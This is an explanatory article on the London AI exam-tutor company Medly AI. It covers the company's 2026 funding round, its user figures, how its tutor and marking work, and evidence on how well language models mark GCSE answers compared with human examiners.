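# Medly AI's $8 million funding round and its AI exam tutor

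## What is Medly AI, and what did it announce in August 2026?

Medly AI is a London company that makes an AI tutor for school exams. Pupils answer practice questions on its website or phone app, and the software immediately marks each answer and explains where they could have gained more marks. It covers GCSEs, which pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland sit at about 16, and A-levels, which they usually sit at 18 and which most university offers depend on. Paul Jung and Kavi Samra, who both studied medicine at University College London (UCL), started the company in 2023.

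On 19 August 2026, the day before GCSE results came out, Medly announced that it had raised $8 million. UKTN's *AI tutor startup Medly lands £6m to scale exam prep platform* converts this to about £5.9 million. Felix Capital, a London venture capital firm, led the round. Two earlier backers, Eka Ventures and Ada Ventures, invested again, and several angels (people who invest their own money) joined them. The Next Web's *Medly AI raises $8m* names four of the angels: Andrey Dobrynin, chief executive of the investment platform InvestEngine; Al Giles, a venture partner at Creator Fund; Jean Hammond, a general partner at LearnLaunch; and Hector Mason, a general partner at Episode 1.

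### What the investors bought

The press calls the deal a seed round, in which a young company sells new shares to investors. The company does not have to repay the money. The investors profit only if somebody later pays more for the shares, in another funding round, a takeover or a stock-market listing, so they look for companies that can grow very fast.

None of the coverage gives Medly's revenue, the amount each investor put in, or a valuation, meaning the price the deal put on the whole company. Without a valuation, outsiders cannot tell what share of Medly the investors bought. An investment of $8 million would buy a fifth of a company worth $40 million after the deal, or a tenth of one worth $80 million.

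Felix Capital's own lawyers, Latham & Watkins, instead call the round a Series A, the usual name for the first large round after the seed stage, in *Latham Advises on US$8 Million Medly AI Series A* (2026). The choice looks deliberate, because earlier that month the firm had labelled a larger Felix investment "seed" in *Latham Advises Felix Capital on Intropy's US$11 Million Series Seed* (2026). The terms have no fixed definition, and Medly has used them loosely before. Samra also called the company's previous round, £1.7 million in February 2025, a seed round, while The Next Web refers to Ada's earlier investment as pre-seed. The label is not much use for comparing Medly with other start-ups. The round's size is more informative, at more than three times that of the previous one.

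It is not entirely clear whether the $8 million includes a government grant. Salivio (2026), in *Medly raises USD $8 million to grow AI tutoring app*, lists the grant alongside the investors' money, but The Next Web reports it separately from the round. The grant is a £300,000 research contract that Medly won in June 2026, and it would make up about 5% of the total at most.

Felix Capital is better known for backing consumer brands than education companies. Asians in Tech's *Angela Chou*, a profile of the Felix investor who led the deal, lists Deliveroo, Farfetch and Peloton among the firm's investments and puts its first three funds at more than $600 million in total. Chou said she backed Medly for its record with "hundreds of thousands of young people", the founders' personal stories and how quickly they had built the company. Ada Ventures is a smaller firm that invests very early and aims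 to back a more diverse range of founders. Molten Ventures, another venture firm, says Ada manages £100 million. Medly calls Eka "an impact focused fund", and Eka's founder, Jon Coker, sits on Medly's board.

### The founders and the company's history

Jung and Samra met at 11, in their first year at Queen Elizabeth's School in Barnet, a north London grammar school (a state school that selects pupils by an entrance exam). Samra grew up on a council estate in Slough and Jung on one in Northolt, where he often translated for parents who spoke little English, according to a company post (Medly AI, 2024). Neither family could afford private tutoring. At medical school, both tutored the children of richer families. In *Medly AI Raises £1.7M to Make Premium Tutoring Accessible to All Students*, a February 2025 interview with London TechWatch, Samra gave that experience as one of the reasons for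 starting Medly. Jung made the same case when he announced the new round, saying that almost a third of 11- to 16-year-olds get some private tutoring and that the practice reinforces "the status quo" for those who cannot afford it.

The Next Web describes Samra and Jung as former NHS doctors. That fits Samra, who qualified in 2021, worked in anaesthetics and taught at UCL's medical school. Jung took longer to qualify because he also did a doctorate in neuropsychiatry. *Filling in the gaps*, an undated article from Queen Elizabeth's School, Barnet, describes him as back in the final year of his medical degree and due to finish in August. Its contents suggest it was written in late 2023, so he would have qualified in August 2024, about a year after he began building Medly and only about two months before the company's October 2024 post described both founders as doctors who had left the NHS.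 His background in coding and research probably matters more to the product than his clinical experience. Jung, now chief executive, wrote the early code, while Samra took on operations and later the teaching content.

Sources differ on whether Medly launched in 2023 or February 2025. The founders began work in August 2023, according to their old school. Endole's *Medly Ai Limited*, a summary of the official company register, gives the company's incorporation date as 1 September 2023. Microsoft soon admitted the company to its start-up programme, with up to £150,000 towards running costs, and UCL's start-up accelerator admitted it a month later. Queen Elizabeth's School signed up its Year 11 pupils, aged 15 or 16, for a trial in which teachers would set homework on the platform. Medly meant this first version when it wrote in October 2024 of its "initial launch last year".

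The later date, February 2025, appears in UKTN, Tech.eu's *Medly AI raises $8M to bring AI-powered tutoring to more students* and Vestbee's *UK edtech firm Medly AI lands $8M to expand AI-powered tutoring* (2026). It cannot be the date of the first release, because London TechWatch reported that month that Medly already had more than 30,000 users. Medly also announced its £1.7 million in funding that month, and by then it offered a free phone app and a web version for full-length exam papers. The company may now count from the web version or the funding news, but none of the three outlets explains the date.

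Medly very probably announced one earlier funding round twice. In October 2024 it announced £1.2 million from a round led by Eka, and four months later it announced £1.7 million, with Eka leading again and Ada contributing £550,000. The first sum plus Ada's contribution comes to almost exactly the second. According to Endole, Medly had two employees and about £917,000 in the bank on 30 September 2024.

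The register also lists two share issues, in July and September 2025, that match no announcement from the time. An investor named Ling Chou joined the board on 11 July, three days after the first. Endole lists no employer for this director, so the entry does not establish a link with Felix Capital's Angela Chou. Investors sometimes pay in stages, so some of the money Medly announced in August 2026 may have arrived a year earlier, but the filings do not show whether it did.

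### How many pupils use it?

Medly reports more than 400,000 users in the UK. It adds that students preparing for exams spend about an hour a day on the service, and that users exchange nearly a million messages a day with the tutor. All of these figures come from the company, which has published a run of user totals since 2024:

| Date | Medly's figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | over 10,000 students | company post, Medly AI |
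| February 2025 | over 30,000 users | introduction to an interview, London TechWatch |
| Christmas 2025 | "200,000+ students" | company landing page, Medly AI |
| August 2026 | "300,000+ students" | company site, as quoted by The Next Web |
| August 2026 | over 400,000 UK users | funding news, Tech.eu |

The last two rows come from the same month and differ by a quarter. This may be harmless, since web pages go out of date and "users" can include parents and teachers who are not "students". But neither number comes with a definition, which matters more than the gap. A sign-up is anyone who has ever opened an account, even a pupil who tried the app once. An active user is someone who used the service within a stated period, such as the past month. A payer has bought a subscription. Most apps with a free version have far fewer active users than sign-ups, and far fewer payers than active users.

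Medly has not said which of these it counts, but the coverage describes users it has "reached", "attracted" or "amassed" since launch, which would fit a running total of sign-ups. Such a total never falls, which is a particular problem for an exam tutor because each summer a whole year group finishes its exams and no longer needs the product but stays in the count.

The company's other figures suggest that far fewer than 400,000 pupils use the tutor on any given day. A million messages a day would be only two and a half for each of them. If an hour with the tutor takes thirty messages, counting both sides, about 33,000 pupils each working for an hour would account for the daily total. Thirty is a guess, but twenty or fifty would still give a figure in the tens of thousands, which would be a respectable daily audience for a company of this age. An older statistic also suggests that many users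 don't stay active. Samra told London TechWatch in early 2025 that 45% of users were still using Medly in their sixth week, so more than half had stopped by then.

The growth rate is harder to make sense of. Salivio and Vestbee both report that the user base has grown by almost 600% since launch. Growth of 600% is a sevenfold increase, which implies that Medly started with about 57,000 users. It had roughly half that many in February 2025 and none in 2023, so the percentage must be measured from another date or based on a different count. In these reports, Medly doesn't say how many users pay, which would show whether the business can support itself.

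### What the money is for

Medly plans to sign up more pupils in the UK and expand abroad, starting with the United States. It has already launched preparation for the SAT, which many American universities use in admissions. By the end of 2026 it plans to add the ACT, a rival admissions test, and Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test high-school students in university-level subjects. Tech.eu also mentions features for pupils who want to read beyond the exam syllabus before university. The company already runs a separate product for university students, Medly Open.

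Some of the money will pay for research into how accurately the software marks and whether it raises attainment. Medly has finished a trial with more than 1,000 pupils but has not published the results. Its best-known claim, that 74% of its GCSE users improved by at least one grade, is therefore still based on a survey of its own users.

The most technical of Medly's plans is to build its own models. Its tutor currently uses a combination of seven large language models, which are AI systems that learn to read and write from huge amounts of text. According to The Next Web, the company wants its own models for marking and teaching in the UK and the European Economic Area, rather than renting general-purpose ones indefinitely. A company that rents models depends on its supplier's prices and updates, and a marking tool is harder to sell to pupils before an exam if a supplier's update can change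 its marks. Because the $8 million has to cover all of these plans, Medly is more likely to adapt an existing model than to train a large one from scratch.

In February 2025 Samra expected Medly AI to begin selling to schools within six months. At Christmas that year, the company still offered subscriptions only to individual students on its landing page, and asked interested schools to send an email.

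### The exams that Medly prepares pupils for

Pupils usually sit their GCSEs in May and June of Year 11, often in eight or nine subjects. In England, grades run from 9, the highest, to 1, and the government treats a 4 as a standard pass and a 5 as a strong pass. Pupils there who get below a 4 in English or maths generally have to keep studying that subject after 16. Wales and Northern Ireland mostly use letter grades. A-levels take two more years, usually in three subjects, and are graded from A* to E. Medly also covers the IGCSE, an international version of the GCSE, and the International Baccalaureate (IB), whose diploma some schools offer instead of A-levels.

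Several exam boards, including AQA, Pearson Edexcel and OCR, write these exams, each setting its own papers and syllabuses. Schools choose a board for each subject, so two pupils taking GCSE English Literature may be studying different books. This is why Medly advertises practice questions for a pupil's own board, which a general chatbot does not provide unless asked.

Each paper comes with a mark scheme, which sets out what earns each mark. For a short science question, it may list three acceptable points worth one mark each. For an essay, it describes several levels of quality, and the examiner decides which level fits the answer best. Two trained examiners will nearly always agree on the science question but will quite often differ by a few marks on the essay, and software that uses the same mark scheme faces the same difficulty. The exam boards decide how many marks each grade requires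 after each summer's exams, so a tutor that predicts a grade has to estimate that threshold as well as the student's marks.

Schools hold mock exams before the real ones, often in the winter of Year 11, to show pupils and teachers what pupils still need to learn. Mock results do not count towards the qualification, but teachers use them when predicting grades. Medly also sells its product during mock season, and promoted its own "Christmas Mocks" in 2025.

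Scotland has a separate exam system, in which pupils mostly take National 5s at about 16 and Highers a year later, and some go on to Advanced Highers. Medly lists none of these exams. The ambition to reach "every UK exam student" comes from The Next Web's headline. Medly's own wording is looser. Jung spoke of giving "every child" a personal tutor, and *Medly AI*, a recruitment profile on Welcome to the Jungle, gives the company's mission as "a personalised AI tutor for every student".

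## How does the AI tutor work?

A pupil using Medly first chooses a subject, an exam board and a topic. After the software marks their answer to a question, a chat panel beside it helps them work out how to earn any marks they missed.

### One question from start to finish

The question in this example is invented. A pupil revising for GCSE Chemistry picks the topic of concentrations and gets a three-mark calculation: "A student dissolves 4.0 g of sodium hydroxide in water to make 250 cm³ of solution. Calculate the concentration in mol/dm³." Chemists measure amounts of a substance in moles, and the question adds that one mole of sodium hydroxide has a mass of 40 g. A dm³ is a litre, or 1,000 cm³. This pupil forgets to convert the volume:

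| Step in the mark scheme | Correct working | The pupil's working | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the number of moles | 4.0 ÷ 40 = 0.10 | 4.0 ÷ 40 = 0.10 | 1 |
| Convert the volume to dm³ | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 0.250 | leaves it as 250 | 0 |
| Divide moles by volume | 0.10 ÷ 0.250 = 0.40 | 0.10 ÷ 250 = 0.0004 | 1 |

The final answer is a thousand times too small, but the pupil still earns two marks out of three. This mark scheme, like many real ones, gives credit for a correct later step even when the pupil carries an earlier mistake into it. A marker that looked only at the final answer would award nothing, so the software needs to process the working too.

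The tutor might now ask which unit of volume the question requires and, if that isn't enough, how many cm³ make a litre, rather than simply telling the pupil to divide 250 by 1,000. Several customer reviews on Medly AI's landing page praise the tutor for not just telling pupils what to do. One A-level student wrote that the side bar "will walk me through and help ME reach an answer". Once the pupil reaches 0.40, the software can record a weakness in converting units and set another question that needs the same step.

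Pupils can type their working or write it on a tablet with a stylus, which is much easier for answers full of fractions and symbols. The company's own research shows one way to give handwriting to a language model. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested general-purpose models on answers from Medly's mock exams. About 44% of the maths answers and 10% of the chemistry answers included handwriting, which the platform had stored as pen strokes on an on-screen canvas. The researchers sent each model an image of the canvas with the question, the mark scheme and a one-line instruction, and the model returned a single number. Medly's live product also explains the mark to the pupil. For work done on paper, it has an "Upload & Mark" tool, according to MyEdSpace (2026), a rival tutoring company.

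### How does it choose what to practise?

Medly offers two study modes. "Learn and Practice" takes a pupil through a topic from scratch or tests them on it after a lesson. "Exam Mode" sets exam-style questions, and pupils can tailor a session to their weak areas and the time they have. The phone app mainly uses quick multiple-choice questions. Medly recommends a computer for longer answers, particularly for the questions worth four to eight marks that often come near the end of a paper. A pupil who only uses the phone app therefore gets less practice at setting out their working, which earned both marks in the chemistry example.

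To find weak topics, the software tracks progress against each point in the specification, which is the exam board's list of what a course covers. MyEdSpace and another competitor's comparison, Tutopiya's *AI Buddy vs Medly AI*, both call the method "Bayesian". In general, a Bayesian system keeps an estimate of how likely the pupil is to know a topic and revises it after every answer. Suppose it starts at 50%. Pupils who know the topic answer correctly 90% of the time, and pupils who don't know it still get 20% right by guessing. After one correct answer, the new estimate is

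(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82, or 82%.

A wrong answer would lower it to 11%. These figures are invented because Medly does not appear to have published its own. Any such estimate can also be off if the marks don't reflect what the pupil knows. The software may send a pupil back to a topic they already know if it misreads a correct answer, or move them on too soon if they copied an answer from a friend.

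### Who writes the questions?

Medly says experienced teachers check all its notes and questions against each exam board's specification, but it does not say that teachers write them. In October 2024, Medly AI described its practice questions as "algorithm-generated", and competitors describe the material as AI-generated and reviewed by teachers. Dow, in *Medly AI vs Save My Exams*, cites customer reviews that complain of content the exam does not assess, or topics from the wrong tier (GCSE maths and science have a Foundation tier and a harder Higher tier). Dow was writing for a competitor that advertises examiner-written resources, so the choice of complaints is hardly neutral, but a teacher's check should catch this kind of mistake.

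Medly also promises that every question a pupil sees will be new. Teachers could still check every question in advance if Medly draws from a large bank and never shows a pupil the same one twice, but not if the software writes questions during the session. Medly's public descriptions do not make clear which method it uses.

### Predicted papers and mock exams

Medly also sets whole "predicted papers", practice papers built around the topics their makers expect to come up that summer. Other revision companies produce them too. According to PMT Education's *Predicted Papers*, experienced educators make such papers by studying past papers, examiners' reports and how often each topic has appeared. Medly advertised "AI-predicted" papers in 2024 but gave no details of its method.

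A predicted paper is a guess, however good the method. Pass Functional Skills' *GCSE predicted papers 2026* points out that exam boards keep the real papers secret and don't release predictions. Past patterns give some guidance, because one paper can't cover a whole course and a topic missing for several years may seem due, but the board doesn't have to bring it back. A predicted paper is still useful as timed practice if its guesses are wrong, but a pupil who stops revising the topics it leaves out risks being tested on them.

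In the Easter holidays of 2025, Medly used these papers to run a free mock exam week with 1,000 places. It released AQA and Edexcel papers in the sciences, English and maths at midnight, one subject area a day for five days, and gave pupils 24 hours to finish each set. The papers were timed, and pupils could attempt each only once. Medly's software marked them, and pupils were due to receive a report with their predicted grades two days after the last exam.

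The sign-up page, Medly AI's *Medly Mocks 2025*, offers "predicted grades" at the top but states further down that the mocks "do not predict or guarantee" official results. The disclaimer is more accurate, because Medly has to estimate the grade boundaries as well as the pupil's marks. No national year group sits its papers, so they have no official boundaries. If a pupil is close to a boundary, a small error in either estimate could change the grade.

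### What do the seven language models do?

Tech.eu calls the combination of seven models "proprietary" and says the tutor also draws on neuroscience and teaching theory. The only breakdown in the coverage comes from Samra's February 2025 interview with London TechWatch, which lists a "teaching theory" model, a "mental state" model and a "progress tracking" model, followed by "etc." If the system still has the same parts, the other four are unnamed. Medly has not said which companies' models it uses.

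The seven "models" may not be seven different pieces of software, because developers often run one model several times with different instructions and give each copy its own name. The word "proprietary" applies to the combination of models, and Medly's plan to replace rented models with its own suggests that other companies built at least some of them.

The table sets what Medly has disclosed beside a plausible way to divide the work. The last column is inference.

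| Job | What Medly has disclosed | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwriting | The product does this | A model that accepts images, perhaps the same one that marks |
| Marking | The product does this; Medly is developing its own marking model | A model compares the answer with the mark scheme |
| Tutoring | A "teaching theory" model | A model sees which marks are missing and writes the next hint |
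| Tracking progress | A "progress tracking" model | A model or ordinary software updates the estimate for each topic |
| Judging motivation | A "mental state" model | A model looks for signs of frustration or boredom |
| Checking replies | "Safety mechanisms" inside the system | A model screens each reply before the pupil sees it |

Dividing the work between models lets the marker use the full mark scheme while keeping the solution from the tutor, which might otherwise reveal it. Developers can also use a small, cheap model for easy jobs and save the expensive one for difficult conversations. But each extra step adds delay and another chance of error. If one model misreads a handwritten 0.40 as 0.90, the next will accurately mark an answer the pupil never gave. Fox and colleagues avoided this by having a single model read and mark the work in one step, so a separate handwriting model is not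 essential.

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a programming tutor with separate components that check each reply before the student sees it. One can reject a reply and send it back for revision, and another removes any solution written in C++. When simulated students push for the answer, at least 95% of replies must stay within the permitted level of help. The checker may also reject no more than 5% of replies meant for students who are honestly stuck, because its designers consider blocking real help the more harmful error. No public information shows whether Medly uses a similar design.

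Samra's interview also mentions a "neuroscientific assessment of motivation and engagement". This probably refers to guesses based on behaviour, because a phone or web app can record what pupils write, how long they take and when they give up, but can't measure brain activity.

### Why would a tutor hold back the answer?

Pupils have to produce the working alone in the exam. A complete solution is easy to follow, so a pupil may read it without finding out whether they could have done it themselves. A hint leaves the missing step for them to do.

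An online experiment gives this idea some support. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared a tutor that guided people through their mistakes with feedback that gave either the correct answer or a ready-made explanation. The researchers expected guidance to take much longer without improving learning. It did take longer, but people corrected 64% of their errors with the tutor's help, and they reported more interest and less frustration. The researchers concluded that the extra time was worthwhile. The 64% figure is weak evidence of what people remembered, though, because correcting a mistake minutes after making it is much easier than avoiding it in an exam months later.

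Language models do not withhold answers like this unless developers design them to. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) tested several models on 10,512 questions from a science learning platform for children. Every model gave away key scientific terms in its opening reply more than 96% of the time, and larger models were no better than smaller ones. The models were modest by late-2026 standards, and a reply can mention a key term without giving the full answer. Still, a company that rents a general-purpose model can't rely on it to withhold answers.

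Medly has also advertised giving pupils answers directly. An older page, Medly AI's *Practice with predicted papers*, advertises a "Snap, Solve and Ask" feature with "instant answers", and in October 2024 the company invited pupils to photograph any exam question for "detailed answers". Recent reviews suggest that the main tutor now guides pupils instead. It is unclear whether the photo feature still gives full answers, which would let pupils bypass the tutor's hints.

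A pupil can also get round a hint by typing "I don't know" until the hints add up to the answer, submitting guesses until one earns the mark, or pasting the question into an ordinary chatbot. *SafeTutors* (2026) notes that students were already exploiting hints and feedback in older tutoring software, and that those who did so tended to learn less. In a survey of college science and technology students, cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

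Medly also has a commercial incentive to make its tutor too helpful. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026), programming students used either a tutor that guided their thinking or one whose suggestions they could copy and paste. By the final session, the guided group was learning more but rated its tutor less favourably. Medly's landing page displays an average review score of 4.8, which is evidence that pupils like the product, but they may not learn the most from the tutor they like best.

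A tutor can also withhold too much help. The pupil in the chemistry example needed only a reminder about units, but a pupil who has never learned about moles needs an explanation first, and another question would only confuse them more. A good human tutor notices this and changes approach. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, researchers had not previously studied whether AI tutors of this kind adjust their help when a student stays stuck.

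### Does it adapt to a pupil's "learning style"?

Reports of the funding round differ on what the tutor adapts to. The Next Web and UKTN say Medly claims it responds to a pupil's "learning style". Tech.eu and Vestbee refer to "learning patterns", the phrase Samra had used in 2025. A learning pattern could just be a record of what the pupil gets wrong, but "learning style" in education usually refers to the idea that each person learns best in a particular way, such as through pictures or speech, and that teaching should match it.

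The best-known assessment of that idea is *Learning Styles* (2008), by the psychologists Pashler, McDaniel and two colleagues. It describes a fair test. Researchers would sort pupils by style, for example into "visual" and "verbal" learners. They would then randomly give pupils in each group either diagrams or text, and set everyone the same test. The idea would pass only if diagrams worked better for the visual learners and text worked better for the verbal ones. If diagrams worked better for both groups, the school should give everybody diagrams and would have no reason to ask about styles.

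Pashler and colleagues found only one study that even arguably showed the required pattern, and it had serious flaws. Better-designed studies had found no benefit. In one, Massa and Mayer gave people an electronics lesson with extra help in either words or pictures. People did no better when the help matched their preference, even though the researchers tried nearly 20 ways of sorting them. Pashler and colleagues accepted that people have real preferences about how they study, but a preference for pictures does not mean that pictures will teach that person more. They also accepted that many versions of the theory remained untested.

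Newer evidence gives slightly more support to matching teaching to learning styles. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants. On average, people whose teaching matched their style scored 0.31 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are). That gain would be worthwhile if it were reliable, but only 26% of the test results showed the pattern that Pashler and colleagues asked for, with at least two styles each doing better with their own kind of teaching. Only five of the 21 studies met the researchers' quality standards. An earlier review, *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, had found no overall improvement. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger judged the benefits too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use.

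Medly would therefore need its own evidence if it does match teaching to learning styles. None of the coverage gives an example of what the tutor would do differently for a "visual" pupil, so the phrase may just be loose marketing language.

Adapting to what a pupil already knows has much better support. Pashler and colleagues themselves point out that new learning builds on old, and that many studies show the best teaching for a beginner differs from the best teaching for somebody who knows the subject. In the chemistry example, the pupil who forgot to convert units would get extra practice at it, and a classmate who converts them reliably would get none. Medly's topic tracking aims to do this. Personalising the wording of an explanation may matter less. *Turning Errors into Successes* also tested adding a personalised explanation to the standard one, and found no evidence that people learned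 more.

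## Can AI mark GCSE answers as well as an examiner?

On practice papers, the best general-purpose language models now mark about as consistently as a human examiner. The main evidence is a test that Medly published in June 2026. Fox and colleagues ran the test. They all work for Medly, and two of them founded it. They tested models that anyone can pay to use, not the marking system that Medly's pupils use.

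### What Medly tested

The material was 32,534 answers by real pupils to 328 questions from Medly's own mock exams in English Language, maths, biology, chemistry and physics. Two qualified examiners marked every answer independently. Almost four-fifths of the answers were in the three sciences and most of the rest were in maths, with only 899 in English. Across all subjects, 15.3% of answers included handwriting or drawing, but pupils typed all the English essays.

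One maths question asked for the highest common factor of 84 and 126, which is the largest whole number that divides both. The mark scheme gave one mark for a correct method, such as breaking either number into primes (84 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 and 126 = 2 × 3 × 3 × 7), and one for the answer, 42. The pupil in the researchers' example drew factor trees by hand, multiplied the shared factors and circled 42. Both examiners and the AI gave the pupil full marks.

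An examiner has little to decide there. One of the English questions instead asked for a description of a storm at sea or a story about an unexpected visitor. It was worth 40 marks, 24 for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy. Both examiners gave the sample story 19, but another examiner could probably justify 17 or 22.

Every model got the same generic one-line instruction and ran at its lowest reasoning setting, which switched off step-by-step reasoning in all but one. Fox and colleagues wanted to test the quickest and cheapest way to use each model, so more reasoning or a better prompt might improve the marking.

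### How the researchers measured agreement

Counting how often two markers give identical marks would treat a one-mark disagreement on an essay as no better than a ten-mark one. Fox and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which squares each gap between the markers and compares the result with chance:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that got mark i from the first marker and mark j from the second. Eᵢⱼ is the expected share after randomly shuffling the second marker's marks among the answers. The weight wᵢⱼ is the squared gap between the two marks, (i − j)². The fraction is therefore the average squared gap between the markers, divided by the average squared gap after shuffling. Identical marks give a QWK of 1, and marks that agree no better than shuffled ones give 0.

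In this invented example, an examiner and two other markers each mark five answers to a four-mark question:

| Answer | Examiner | Marker B | Squared gap | Marker C | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | | 0.4 | | 0.8 |

Shuffling would give an average squared gap of 3.2 for either marker. Marker B's QWK with the examiner is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 3.2 = 0.875, and marker C's is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 3.2 = 0.75. Marker C disagreed with the examiner once and marker B twice, but C's single two-mark gap counts for more than B's two one-mark gaps.

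The researchers calculated QWK separately for each question and then averaged the results, giving a six-mark question six times the weight of a one-mark question. On a widely used scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement and anything higher as "almost perfect". Those labels come from general statistics and aren't based on what a fair exam needs.

### The results, and what the marking cost

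For each model, Fox and colleagues averaged its QWK with the first examiner and its QWK with the second. They compared that average with the QWK between the two examiners. These are the results for the best model in each subject:

| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiners with each other | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.10 (0.04 to 0.14) |
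| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
| Science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | +0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) |

The science difference appears off by 0.01 because of rounding. The researchers calculated the intervals by randomly redrawing the set of questions 2,000 times and recalculating the difference each time. The maths interval starts at zero, so the best maths model was level with the examiners or very slightly ahead.

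The English result is the most surprising, since essays are the hardest answers to mark consistently. But the examiners' own agreement was also lowest there, which made it easier for the models to beat. The table also slightly overstates the models' performance, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing the scores, and some of a winner's lead is usually luck. This probably doesn't matter much here, because most of the models tested marked maths and science about as consistently as a second examiner, and the differences between models were small.

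Bigger models were not reliably better, which keeps the cost down. Claude Haiku 4.5 in English and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in maths and science both did better than the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8. Marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120 at list prices. That covers only the mark, and explaining it and discussing it with the pupil costs more because it takes far more text. Any competitor can rent the same models at the same prices, so cheap and accurate marking alone gives Medly little advantage.

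### Why beating the examiners is a lower bar than it sounds

Two examiners who agree at only 0.65 are both making a fair number of errors, so a model can exceed that figure and still be some way from marking perfectly.

If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.65, an error-free marker's would correlate with each examiner's at about 0.81. This assumes that each examiner's mark is the mark the answer deserves plus a personal error, and that the two examiners' errors are independent and equally large. If V is the variance of the deserved marks (the square of their standard deviation) and U is the variance of the errors, the correlation between the examiners' marks is V ÷ (V + U), because they have only the deserved part in common. The correlation between an error-free marker and either examiner is the square root of that, and √0.65 is about 0.81.

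Even a perfect marker could not score much above 0.81 in English, because the examiners' own marks contain errors. The same calculation puts the ceiling at 0.92 in maths and 0.83 in science. The best English model's score was roughly two-thirds of the way from the examiners' level of agreement to the ceiling, the best science model's about two-fifths and the best maths model's a quarter.

This treats QWK as a correlation, which is only approximately right, because QWK also falls when one marker spreads the marks more widely than the other. Allowing for that lowers the English ceiling to about 0.79.

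The result still holds, because on the same assumptions a model that agrees with examiners more closely than they agree with each other has less error than a single examiner. But "as good as an examiner" is a modest standard in English, where errors would account for about a third of the variance in an examiner's marks. The assumption that examiners' errors are independent could also be wrong. If both examiners are too easily impressed by long words, the calculation treats that shared error as part of the deserved mark, and a model that makes the same error appears more accurate than it is.

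### The limits of the comparison

Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their questions imitate official papers but do not come from them, and that two examiners can't represent all examiners. In real exams, the boards train examiners on each mark scheme before marking starts, a step called standardisation, and treat a senior examiner's mark as the correct one. Medly's researchers describe their examiners as qualified but mention neither standardisation nor a senior examiner. Two examiners who had not practised on the same sample answers would probably agree with each other less, which would make it easier for the AI to outperform them.

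The English figure is based on eight questions, so another eight might have given a noticeably different result, and the interval around the figure is also uncertain. English Language was the only essay subject tested. Medly covers A-levels too, and the test provides no evidence on how well it marks history essays, where the marker has to judge whether the facts and the argument are right as well as the writing. The maths and science answers all came from the Higher tier, so the test left out pupils taking Foundation papers, many of whom are working towards a grade 4.

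A bigger limitation is that the test did not use Medly's live system, which combines several models with unpublished prompts. That system might well be more accurate than a rented model with a one-line instruction, since Medly has had three years to improve it. It might also be worse in places, because two university studies from autumn 2026 found that extra instructions can do harm. Medly does not appear to have published the same test for its own system, though it could do so with little extra work because it already has the answers and the examiners' marks.

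The test also did not cover explanations. A model can give the right total while crediting the wrong step, and on a two-mark question it has a fair chance of doing so by luck. The benchmark would count that mark as accurate, but a pupil who read the explanation would learn something false.

### A small bias near a grade boundary

In English, the models differed mainly in how harshly they marked. Fox and colleagues measured this by subtracting the average of the two examiners' marks from the model's mark and dividing by the marks available. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were the most neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B were the harshest.

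QWK is not very sensitive to this kind of error. Suppose two markers have a QWK of 0.75 on a 40-mark essay, and each one's marks have a standard deviation of 7. If one of them becomes two marks harsher on every essay, QWK falls only to 0.72, but losing two marks could lower the grade of a pupil just above a grade boundary.

Random errors partly cancel out over a whole exam, but a consistent bias adds up. On an exam with 40 four-mark questions, a marker who misses by about half a mark per question, in either direction at random, will typically be about three marks out on the total of 160. A marker who is too harsh by 3% of the available marks takes off an average of an eighth of a mark per question, too little to notice on a single answer, but every pupil loses almost five marks overall. If the grade boundaries are 12 marks apart and pupils are evenly spread between them, 40% of pupils drop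 a grade.

An exam board could correct for a bias like that by lowering its grade boundaries, if the bias were the same for everyone. If Medly takes the grade boundaries for its mocks from past exams marked by people, a model that marks harshly will predict grades that are too low. The simplest remedy is to have examiners mark a sample of answers and adjust the model's marks by the average difference, although a new model would need a new correction.

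Human marking also has problems near grade boundaries. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English*, from August 2026, covers research suggesting that many thousands of pupils could have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades. A single model would at least apply the same marking tendencies to every pupil. This is a reasonable argument for using AI somewhere in marking, though it would be stronger if the model's errors were the same for strong and weak answers.

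### Results from university marking are less encouraging

AI models did not mark as well as human markers in the largest recent study of British degree work. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. These models are a little older than the best ones in Medly's test. The researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments, then had each model mark the rest using the version that worked best for it.

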